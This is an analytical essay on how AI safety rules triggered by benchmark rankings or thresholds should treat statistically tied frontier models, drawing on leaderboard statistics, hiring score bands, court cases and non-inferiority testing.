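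### The winner's curse

The top entry in a noisy ranking is likely to be lucky as well as good, so its score tends to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The size of the effect depends on how many close rivals there are. If two equally good models have independent scores with a standard error of 1.8 points, the higher score will on average be 1.0 point above their true ability. With thirteen such models, the highest will on average be about 3.0 points above it. In practice the effect is usually smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks, so their errors move together, and because the rivals are rarely all equally good.

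Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the same random draws. For each draw, they take the first-place entry's score in that draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks. They average this excess over the 5,000 draws and scale it down to match the noise in a 500-task test. For the leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the inflation is 0.90 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry drops 0.60 points to 78.2%, so its gap to the leaders shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

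They checked the correction in two ways. First, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. (This inflation is about 1.4 times as large on half a test as on the full test.) Second, they simulated leaderboards of models with known true abilities, based on SWE-bench Verified. There, the correction cut the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

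The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. If a waiting period like Anthropic's had applied to every model that "advances the frontier" on this leaderboard, it would have begun up to 13 times that year, about half of them for gains no larger than the estimated effect of luck on the leaders' scores.

A rule about "matching" the best model has the opposite problem and may miss an equally good newcomer. The recorded best score is inflated, but the newcomer's score is not if its developer tested it once and reported the result, so the newcomer will tend to score slightly below the record. If the developer tries several versions and submits the best, the newcomer's score is inflated too, and the correction does not cover that kind of selection.

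### Fourteen leaderboards

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Entries in top tier | Estimated inflation of top score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 6 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 5 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 9 | 1.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 5 | 3.1 |
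| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 3 | 0.5 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 2 | 0.1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 2 | 1.1 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 4 | 1.9 |
| LiveBench Instructions | 50 | 81 | 19 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench, all three pooled | 318 | 81 | 1 | 0.1 |

The results all come from Xu and colleagues and use 80% rank intervals. The two 50-task tests have the most inflated top scores, and one of them has 19 joint leaders. But the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, which simulate customer service, each have 114 tasks and seven entries, yet Retail has five joint leaders and Telecom has a single leader. Telecom's seven entries are far enough apart to form six tiers, although that result may depend more than most on how closely related the tasks are.

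Combining tests can break a tie, as the LiveBench rows show. Of the same 81 models, 2, 4 and 19 tie for the lead in the three categories, but one model is clearly ahead when all 318 tasks are pooled.

The figure of 12 of 14 is not a reliable guide to how often ties occur elsewhere. The 14 benchmarks belong to only five families, and one benchmark is the sum of three others. Several also cover a wide range of old and new models, whereas a relative trigger depends mainly on the few strongest. Those models' scores are closer together than the rest, so they may well be tied more often.

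### Rank intervals from head-to-head tests

Neuhof and Benjamini build rank intervals from paired tests between models instead of resampling whole leaderboards. For each model, they count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Among *M* models, a model's best plausible rank is one plus the number that are significantly better, and its worst is *M* minus the number that are significantly worse.

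The three models from earlier scored 82%, 78% and 74% on separate 500-task tests, and only the top and bottom models differ significantly. The 82% model has no model clearly above it and one clearly below, so its rank interval is 1 to 2. The 78% model could hold any rank from 1 to 3, and the 74% model's interval is 2 to 3.

To limit false differences, Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. On a leaderboard with 173 entries, the most lopsided comparison in each direction would need a *p*-value below about 0.00015 to count as a difference. The resulting intervals are wide but reliable. Their coverage was 98% in the simulations where the bootstrap's coverage fell to 66%.

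The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm had earlier developed a similar method to rank countries by pupils' test scores and neighbourhoods by social mobility. They compute an interval for the difference between one item's score and each of the others, making the intervals wide enough that there is a 95% probability that they all contain the true differences. They then count how many intervals lie wholly above or below zero. One version of the method covers the rank of a single item chosen in advance, another covers every item's rank at once, and a third lists all the items that could be among the best few.

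A regulator can use the first of these to check whether a particular new model could be the best. The regulator needs one of the stricter versions to list every model that could be among the leaders, or to pick the top scorer and then check how secure its place is. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their intervals, which cover one model at a time, do not support choosing a model after seeing the ranking.

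Their main contribution is a method for leaderboards that combine many datasets. A model can be first on one dataset and tenth on another, even when both results are precise. To predict a model's rank on a new dataset of the same kind, they compute its rank interval on every existing dataset, sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and take a low value from the first list and a high value from the second as the predicted range. On TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets, they used the 13th of the lower ends and the 39th of the upper ends. With those settings, the method guarantees only that the range will contain the model's rank at least 45% of the time.

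Adding datasets does not narrow these intervals, because they measure real variation in what a model is good at. A wide interval is a reason to doubt that any single ranking exists, which matters for a law about general capability. A rule about one danger, such as help with weapons, requires only the ranking on that danger.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

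In 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a probability distribution for each capability rather than a single estimate. Epoch publishes the mean with a 90% credible interval. If the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, the true value has a 90% probability of lying in that interval, which is not how a confidence interval can be interpreted. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare AI models directly. Anyone with the full results can compute the probability that one AI model is more capable than another, which is closer to what a relative trigger needs than two separate intervals.

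Comparing the models' separate intervals can mislead because of how Epoch fixes the scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, so those two scores have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. A model well above 150 has a wider interval partly because the size of one point on the scale is uncertain. All the current leaders share that error, so their intervals may overlap even when their order is fairly clear.

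The leading models were very close in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These ties are between rounded scores, and the scores can change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Fable 5.1 at 164, two points behind Astra. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, so an unchanged model's score can move by as much as its gap to the leader.

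Intervals for older models suggest how large a gap has to be. Epoch AI lists 90% intervals for successive record holders in 2024 and 2025, and they are roughly three to five points wide:

| Model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

If today's intervals are similar, a two-point gap is too small to separate two leading models. The frontier advanced by 14 points a year over this period, so a two-point gap equaled about seven weeks of progress.

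Scores are close partly because the tests are too easy for strong models. Epoch assigns WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, the formula predicts 98.0% for a model at 164 and 98.7% for one at 166. That difference is far too small to detect on a test of ordinary size. On WeirdML, the predictions are 82% and 84%, a difference only slightly easier to detect.

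Perfect scores cause another difficulty, because the statistical model cannot handle a score of exactly 100% and Epoch lowers it to 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, 99.9% is the expected score for a model with an ECI of about 178, while 99% is the expected score at about 167. Other benchmarks dilute the effect, but the choice of 99.9% is arbitrary and matters more as more models reach 100%. Tim H (2026) criticises the index on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A credible interval computed with one replacement value does not include the uncertainty about which value to use.

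### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a task a model can complete. Task length is the time human experts need, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve for the probability of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

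The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks about half the time, then with six runs per task, chance variation between runs would account for less than a tenth of the variance in task results, and differences between tasks would account for the rest.

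The intervals become very wide once a model can do nearly everything in the suite, because few of the tasks are still difficult for it. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals about two years of progress at the rate METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, a doubling roughly every seven months. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

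Two models whose horizon intervals overlap may still be statistically distinguishable, because they attempted the same tasks and share much of the error. Some of that error comes from the times humans took on the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's intervals widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

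Errors of this kind matter much more for a fixed threshold than for a relative trigger. If every time-horizon estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3, the ranking stays the same, but a model that METR estimates at four hours would really be above nine hours, and a rule with an eight-hour threshold would wrongly exclude it.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Two models with horizons of 5 and 20 minutes may therefore be nearly equal in ability, even though one horizon is four times the other. Above 30 minutes, where all the current leaders are, the curve is close to the one METR assumes.

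### Arena's shared ranks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by votes from people who compare two anonymous answers. Each model has a score and a 95% interval. Under Arena's long-standing rule for shared ranks, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,492 and 1,485, each plus or minus 6. The first two intervals overlap, so both models rank first. The third model's interval ends at 1,491, so it overlaps the second model's interval, which starts at 1,486, but not the first's, which starts at 1,494. The third model therefore ranks second, even though two models are listed above it.

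The rule effectively reports the best rank each model could plausibly hold and omits the worst. It also relies on whether intervals overlap, a shortcut that makes too many models look tied. In this example, two scores must differ by more than 12 points to get different ranks, although a direct test of the difference would require a gap of only about 8.5 points if the errors were independent.

With enough votes, the intervals shrink and Arena can separate models that users would hardly tell apart. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of the votes that pick a winner.

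### Where the gaps are clear

Even on SWE-bench Verified, where 13 entries tie for the lead, the 173 entries form 15 tiers, so most are clearly behind the leaders. Similarly, among Epoch's older record holders, neighbours such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have overlapping intervals, but o3 is clearly ahead of o1, which came out four months earlier.

Scores can also differ clearly between groups of developers. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. A rule that depended only on whether a model was in the leading group would often be easy to apply to such a model.

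Two models can be nearly tied overall but differ more in particular fields. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trails it by three, 164 to 167, on software engineering. Policymakers designing a trigger for automated AI research might give more weight to the software engineering score and so treat Claude Fable 5.1 as the leader.

Ties at the top can also end quickly. On November 11, less than three weeks after the October tie, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. That is eight points above the score Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had shared, or nearly seven months of progress at the earlier rate. If the change to the Bayesian model came between the two reports, it may account for some of the difference, but eight points is much more than the width of the intervals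 Epoch gave for earlier models.

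## What should a rule do when models tie for a place at the top?

If a rule imposes a duty on the top models, it should usually cover every model that the data cannot separate from the last one that qualifies. A regulator can impose a duty on four models about as easily as on three, so it seldom needs a tiebreak. A rule about "matching" the best model is harder to apply, because the side with the burden of proof will lose most ties.

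### Three places, five models

Suppose a rule covers the three most capable models on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks. Five models, A to E, score 80, 79, 78.5, 78.2 and 74, and the difference between any two of them has a standard error of 1.5 points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a model is significantly worse than another if it trails by more than 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The first four models are within 1.8 points of one another, so their order is uncertain. E is 4.2 points behind D, so it clearly ranks below the other four.

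The simplest rule ranks models by raw score and covers the top three, A, B and C. D misses the top three by 0.3 points, a fifth of a standard error. If the models' true abilities equaled their scores and the errors were independent, C would finish in the top three on about 67% of new tests and D on about 54%. Despite this modest difference, the rule imposes a duty on C's developer and none on D's.

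If C and D had exactly the same score, the rule would also need a tiebreak, such as release date or alphabetical order. Xu and colleagues assume an "arbitrary but fixed" tiebreak in their mathematics, which is harmless there because nobody gains or loses by it. But a developer could reasonably object to paying for a safety programme because of its model's name.

Raw order always covers exactly three models, and anyone can apply it once the scores are out. But it is easy to manipulate, since C's developer could escape the duty by deliberately failing four more tasks. If A's developer released two near-copies of its model that scored 79.9 and 79.8, they would take second and third place and free B and C from the duty, although neither B nor C had changed. Counting developers or model families instead of single models would prevent this.

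A lottery would draw three of the four tied models. Each would have a three-in-four chance of being covered, and no developer could influence a properly run draw. But a lottery discards some information that statistically tied scores still contain. It would exempt A one time in four, even though A would finish in the top three on about 96% of fresh tests.

Igou, Girardot and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse Impact and Utility*, simulated hiring the top fifth of candidates on two police entrance exams. On the first exam, hiring strictly in order of score produced a group that averaged 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing at random among tied candidates lowered the average to between 1.54 and 1.66, depending on how the employer grouped them. On the second exam, the average fell from 1.58 to between 1.33 and 1.41.

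A lottery makes sense when a rule can cover only a limited number of models, for example if a testing body has the staff to examine only three. Most safety duties have no such limit, and drawing lots would leave a possibly dangerous model uncovered just to keep the number at three.

Another option is to cover every model that is not shown to be worse than third place. The rule would then cover D, which trails C by 0.3 points, but not E, which trails by 4.5. To avoid coverage, C's developer would have to make its model fail about 28 more tasks, because C would have to fall 2.5 points below D, the new third-placed model. Adding the two near-copies of A would not remove any model from coverage either, because third place would rise to 79.8 and B, C and D would all still be within 2.5 points of it.

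The drawback is that the rule's coverage depends on how precise the test is. If the standard error were 3 points instead of 1.5, a model would have to trail by 4.9 points before it was shown to be worse, and the rule would also cover E. If a very large test reduced the standard error to 0.15 points, D would be shown to be worse than C and the rule would no longer cover D, although a difference of 0.3 points hardly matters.

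A fixed margin avoids both problems. If the rule covers every model within 2 points of third place, the line is at 76.5 whatever the size of the test, and A, B, C and D are above it. Developers can work out in advance what score would bring a model under the rule, at least until a rival's release changes the third-place score. But the result depends heavily on the margin, which someone has to justify. A margin of 5 points would also include E. Scores close to the line are also uncertain, as with any fixed threshold.

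The last option is to cover the top three models, then keep adding models down the table until the first clear gap between neighbours. Here the gap of 4.2 points between D and E is clear, so the rule covers four models. But suppose another developer releases a model that scores 76, which is 2.2 points behind D and 2 points ahead of E. Neither gap is clear, so the rule now covers E too, although E's score has not changed and is 6 points behind the leader's.

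| Option | Models covered | Fairness | Predictability | Openness to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw order with a tiebreak | A, B, C | Separates C from D over 0.3 points | High once scores are out | C escapes by failing 4 more tasks; near-copies displace rivals |
| Lottery among tied models | Three of A, B, C and D | Equal chances, but may exempt the top scorer | None before the draw | The draw is secure, but developers can still try to stay out of it |
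| All not shown to be worse than third place | A, B, C, D | Treats unresolved cases alike | Depends on the test's precision | C must fail about 28 more tasks; noisier tests cover more models |
| All within 2 points of third place | A, B, C, D | Same line for everyone, if the margin is justified | High, until third place moves | C must fail about 24 more tasks |
| Cut at the first clear gap | A, B, C, D | Can cover models far behind the leaders | Low | One new release can bring in a rival |

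The third and fourth options work best together. The rule would cover every model except those shown to be worse than third place by more than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points, a model would have to trail C by about 4.5 points to be exempt on the present test, and by little more than 2 on a very precise one. E, exactly 4.5 points behind, would be borderline. The rule doesn't fix the number of models covered in advance, which is awkward for a regulator with a fixed budget but acceptable for a duty that developers carry out themselves.

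Broadcasters tried several of these approaches in 2015, when 17 Republican presidential candidates in the United States wanted to take part in televised debates. For the first main debate, in August, Fox News took the ten candidates with the highest average in five national polls. John Kasich took tenth place with about 3.2%, and Rick Perry came eleventh with about 1.8%. If the polls reached a combined 2,000 or so Republican voters, the standard error of that gap was about half a point, so sampling error alone probably did not decide who got the last place in the debate.

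For its September debate, CNN planned to average polls going back to mid-July, which would have reduced the random error but given little weight to Carly Fiorina's rise after the August debate. Two weeks before the debate, CNN changed its rule to admit anyone in the top ten in the more recent polls, and eleven candidates took part. By November, Fox Business had replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold of 2.5%, which Chris Christie and Mike Huckabee missed. Anyone ranking AI models has to make the same choice as CNN, because older results add precision but may not reflect the current frontier.

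### Score bands in public hiring

American public employers have long had to decide whether a candidate with 92 on a test is really better than one with 91. Many use score banding, which treats all the scores within a certain range as equal and lets the employer choose among those candidates on other grounds. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998), in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection*, give the standard formula, which Wayne Cascio and colleagues had proposed in 1991:

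Band width = *C* × *SD* × √(1 − *r*) × √2

*SD* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. *r* is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. *SD* × √(1 − *r*) is the standard error of one person's score, and multiplying it by √2 gives the standard error of the difference between two people's scores. *C* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. At that level, with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the band is 8.8 points wide.

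The standard error of a difference between two of the five models is 1.5 points, so a 95% band is 1.96 × 1.5, or 2.9 points wide. The band runs from the top score of 80 down to 77.1 and contains A, B, C and D.

Employers use two kinds of band. With a fixed band, the employer hires everyone in the band before moving on to the next one. With a sliding band, the range moves down as soon as the top scorer is hired. If these were job candidates and a sixth had scored 76.5, that person would start outside the sliding band but enter it once A was hired, because the band would then run from 79 to 76.1. A sliding band suits hiring because each appointment fills a vacancy. If a rule used one to assign a duty, the band would move down as each model was covered and eventually reach the bottom of the table, so a trigger needs a band that stays in place.

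San Francisco used sliding bands after its 1989 police promotion exams, which white candidates passed at higher rates than minority candidates. The band for sergeants was 4.0 points wide and included 52 of 747 candidates, while the band for assistant inspectors was 5.48 points wide and included 71 of 831. The city planned to make its first 100 promotions in strict order of score and another 15 from within the bands, choosing minority officers first. A district court rejected race as the only criterion within a band but accepted a revised plan that also considered professional conduct, education, and training and experience.

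The police union appealed, arguing that the higher scorer of any two candidates was still more likely to be the better one. Wallace (1992), writing for a federal appeals court in *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission*, upheld the plan. The union's statistical point was correct, but the lower court had heard evidence that adding other criteria could improve the choice. Wallace found no clear error in the lower court's conclusion that banding was at least about as valid as strict ranking.

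San Francisco multiplied the standard error of a single score by 1.96 and left out the √2, which would have widened the bands to 5.7 and 7.7 points. Without it, the bands correspond to a confidence level of about 83%, not 95%, for the difference between two candidates. Bowler and Wuensch (2013) object that the usual formula describes how observed scores spread around a person's true score, while an employer knows the observed score and wants to estimate the true one. Neither issue decided the San Francisco case, but each could change which candidates, or which models, are inside the band.

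Nine years later, white firefighters in Chicago argued that banding amounted to "race norming", the illegal practice of adjusting test scores by race. Posner (2001), in *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, held that banding is not race norming unless an employer adopts it to make one group's scores look higher. He compared it to a school's switch from number grades to letter grades, which helps a student with 90, who gets the same A as a student with 100, and hurts a student with 89, who gets the same B as a student with 80. He wrote that banding is most attractive when the people tested have a narrow range of ability, because small differences in their scores then mean least.

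Both courts were deciding what discrimination law allowed, and American law on race-conscious measures has since become stricter, but their acceptance of the statistical reasoning is still useful for AI rules. The dispute in each case was mainly about what the employer did inside the band. A regulator that used discretion to choose among tied models would face the same kind of dispute. A rule that covers all the tied models avoids this because the regulator doesn't have to choose among them.

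### Do bands contradict themselves?

The psychologist Frank Schmidt argued in 1991 that all banding in hiring was "fatally flawed logically". In the band from 80 to 77.1, a candidate with 77.2 counts as equal to one with 80, who is 2.8 points ahead, but not to one with 77.0, who is only 0.2 points behind.

Critics also argue that chains of ties would eventually bring everyone into the band, according to the course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) brought together supporters, critics and neutral observers, but they did not reach agreement.

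*Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding (1995)* accepts the inconsistency but denies that it is a sufficient reason to reject banding, because many other measurement and decision systems share it. For example, a pass mark of 60 treats scores of 60 and 100 alike but separates 59 from 60. This reply shows that the objection also applies to other systems, but it does not explain why anyone should accept the inconsistency.

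A better answer is to anchor the band to one model, here the third-placed one, which also stops the chain. The band then includes every model that the data do not show to be worse than the third-placed one, though these models may not all be equal. A model just outside the band may be tied with one just inside, but it is not tied with the third-placed model.

Very wide bands are a more practical problem. According to *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability*, a band is likely to be wider than the standard deviation of the scores when reliability is moderate or low, and it then includes a large share of applicants. By the standard formula with 95% confidence, the band is wider than one standard deviation whenever reliability is below about 0.87. Reliability depends on how much the people or models being compared really differ, so a benchmark that clearly separates strong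 models from weak ones may still be unreliable among the leaders.

### How large can the tied group become?

A German benchmark shows how much the size of the tied group can vary. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 models on tasks from public administration, to help government offices choose between them. For each task, they counted the models they could not distinguish from the top scorer:

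| Task | Models in the leading group, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Summarising documents | 1 |
| Answering questions | 16 |
| Extracting topics | 7 |
| All three combined | 10 |

A rule that covered the leading group would apply to one developer's model for summarising but to 16 models for answering questions. Dalerci and colleagues compare each model only with the leader, so a model cannot join the group by tying with another member. But they treat models as tied if their confidence intervals overlap, and scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so some of the 16 may be demonstrably behind the leader.

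The count also depends on how much weight each dataset gets. MÖVE weights its datasets equally, so small collections written for German administration count as much as large existing ones. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted the datasets by size, the leading group fell from 16 models to 4 for question answering and from 7 to 1 for topic extraction. They kept the equal weights because the smaller datasets are closer to the real work and models are less likely to have seen them in training. That is sensible for a buyer's guide, but in a law the choice of weights would determine whether 12 models had a duty, so the law or the regulator should set the weights before anyone sees the results.

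The intervals also leave out some sources of error, such as the choice of language model that MÖVE uses to mark some answers. When two models marked the same answers for faithfulness to the source text, their average scores differed by 0.075, more than twice the width of a typical confidence interval for question answering. The ranking may not change if one marker scores every model lower, but the two markers also disagreed about which answers were better.

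Dalerci and colleagues suggest that an office choosing within the leading group should look at other qualities, such as energy use or transparency, just as an employer applies a second criterion within a band. This works for a buyer, who needs only one model. A regulator that could inspect only a few of the tied models could do something similar, starting with those that have the most users or the weakest safeguards. Unlike release date or a lottery, such a tiebreak gives a reason for inspecting one model before another.

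British debates about schools and hospitals suggest how developers might respond to a ranking. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, argue that uncertainty limits how precisely anyone can compare institutions, and that adjusting for pupils' earlier results or patients' illnesses improves league tables but does not remove this problem. They also warn that institutions may change their behaviour to improve their rank. Under a relative trigger, a developer may instead want a lower rank if that would spare it the duty. It might hold back a model's performance on the official test while advertising better results from its own tests.

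### Who has to prove that a model "matches" the best?

A rule can cover every model that matches the most advanced one, instead of counting places. Suppose a match means scoring less than 3 points behind the leader, so the equivalence margin is 3 points. A new model scores 2 points below the leader, again with a standard error of 1.5. The measured gap is inside the margin, but the true gap may be 3 points or more.

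A one-sided 95% bound is 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, from the estimate. The lower bound for the new model is therefore about −4.5, which means that it could plausibly be 4.5 points worse than the leader. The upper bound is about +0.5, so it could also be slightly better. The result depends on what the rule requires and from whom:

| Who must show what | What the data would have to show | Result |
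|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the model matches the leader | Lower bound above −3 | It is −4.5, so there is no duty |
| The developer must show that the model is worse at all | Upper bound below 0 | It is +0.5, so the duty applies |
| The developer must show that the model does not match | Upper bound below −3 | It is +0.5, so the duty applies |

The model is the same in each row. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities can produce either result because the burden of proof shifts from one party to the other at the compute threshold.

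Who bears the burden of proof also determines which mistakes are common. If the regulator has to prove a match, a model that is truly as good as the leader escapes the rule about 36% of the time on this test. If the developer has to prove that its model is worse at all, an equally good model escapes only 5% of the time, but a model that is truly 3 points behind is still covered about 36% of the time. If the developer has to prove that its model is more than 3 points behind, the rule covers 95% of models that are truly 3 points behind, but also about 62% of those that are truly 5 points behind.

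The regulator's version is a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use when a new drug may be cheaper or safer than an established one and only has to be nearly as effective. The researchers start by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least a set margin, and they must produce evidence against that. A small, noisy study therefore fails. In an ordinary test, where researchers start by assuming no difference, the same study could seem to support a match just because it didn't detect a difference.

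An equivalence test also checks that the new drug is not better by more than the margin. A rule that covers models which "match or exceed" the best doesn't need this check, because it should cover a much better model anyway. The check would matter for a rule that treated two rivals as equal.

With enough data, a test could show that the new model is worse than the leader but still close enough to count as matching it. If the gap stayed at 2 points while the standard error fell to 0.5, the bounds would be about −2.8 and −1.2, both below zero but inside the margin. The rule in the second row of the table would then release the model from the duty, while those in the first and third would not. A rule about matching should therefore use the margin whichever side bears the burden of proof. Otherwise, a developer with a large enough test could escape the duty by proving that its model was worse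 by a trivial amount.

### Choosing the margin

Medical researchers usually justify a non-inferiority margin in two steps. First they estimate how much better the established drug is than no treatment, because a margin that large could let a useless drug pass. Then they choose a smaller loss that patients and doctors would accept in return for the new drug's advantages. In the five-model example, E corresponds to no treatment if everyone agrees that it needs no special duties. E is 6 points behind the leader, so a margin of 6 would make even E a match, and the margin has to be well below that.

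The second step requires some link between test scores and the outcome that the rule is about. Aguinis and colleagues (1998) made this point about hiring. Two candidates whose test scores are tied may still perform quite differently at work, because few hiring tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. They therefore proposed working backwards from performance:

1. Find how far apart two people's performance ratings must be before the difference is reliable.
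2. Use past data to find how much the predicted rating rises with each point on the test.
3. Convert the range of ratings into a range of test scores.

In their example, the top interview score was 5. Job performance ratings were reliably different if they were at least 37 points apart, and each additional interview point predicted 45 more rating points. Dividing 37 by 45 gives a band of about 0.8 interview points, so every candidate who scored from 4.19 to 5 was in the top group. At the same confidence level, the standard formula would have given a band of about 0.3 points.

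Critics replied that employers would not know which measure of performance to use, and that the wider bands made tests less useful. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) answered in *A Clarifying Note on Differences* that even an imperfect measure of job performance is closer than a test score to what employers care about. They recommended the standard formula only where no performance data exist.

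The method doesn't work when test scores are only weakly related to performance. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two, and unreliable performance ratings, their table gives a band of 4.47 points on a test scored from 1 to 5. That is wider than the whole scale, so the test could not separate anyone.

An AI regulator could similarly work backwards from risk to set the margin. Suppose experiments showed that a model with 10 more points on a biology benchmark enabled 5 more novices in every 100 to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. If the regulator decided that a difference of 1 novice in 100 was too small to justify different treatment, the margin would be 2 points. Such experiments are expensive, and the margin would need regular review because the relationship may change as models improve. But this method would require the regulator to state how much extra risk it was prepared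 to ignore.

A margin should be the largest score difference that doesn't matter for the rule's purpose, which does not depend on the number of tasks in the test. It should not simply copy the width of a 95% band, because the band covers differences too small to detect with the test and widens as the test gets worse. Robert Guion, one of the neutral observers in the article by Campion and colleagues, took a similar view. According to the course outline, he held that an organisation should start from its goals, for which even a statistically significant difference may not be important.

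### Clear leads and level rivals

The burden of proof matters just as much for company commitments that depend on competitors, such as Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead. That promise depends on a forecast of rivals' progress, but capability scores would probably be part of the evidence.

Suppose a developer has promised to delay a release whenever it has a clear lead. It leads its nearest rival by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The true lead could plausibly be anything from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the developer does not have a clear lead and can release the model. If it had instead promised to delay unless the rival was shown to be within 3 points, it would have to wait, because a lead of 4.5 points is plausible.

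The first version also rewards weak testing. A lead of 4 points would trigger the duty on the present test, but not on a test a quarter of the size, where the standard error would double to 3 points and the developer would need a lead of about 4.9 points.

Clauses about leads are also weak when several developers are tied for first. If four are tied, none has a clear lead, so a promise to be more careful when ahead binds none of them, even if all four made it, whereas a rule about matching the best model would bind them all. Ties among the leading models are common, so a lead clause may be inactive much of the time, including when several companies are close to a dangerous capability and competition between them is strongest.

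A clause that relaxes safeguards once a rival is level needs the opposite default. The developer should have to show that the rival trails by less than the margin. In the example, the rival may be 4.5 points behind, so the developer could not show this and the safeguards would stay. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly kept safeguards in place when there was doubt. The developer would also need to test both models under the same conditions, because giving the rival's model more attempts or better software could make it look level when it was behind.

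## Which way should a fixed threshold decide when the result is uncertain?

A rule with a fixed threshold should favor the less harmful mistake. If missing a dangerous model is worse than burdening a safe one, the rule should apply to models that score somewhat below the threshold, and if the reverse is true, only to models that score somewhat above it. The right distance from the threshold depends on how many times worse one mistake is than the other and on the size of the measurement error.

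### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model is truly above the threshold, given its score. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the rule triggers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does not trigger, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Triggering is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

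If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/(1 + 9), so the rule should act whenever the probability is above 10%.

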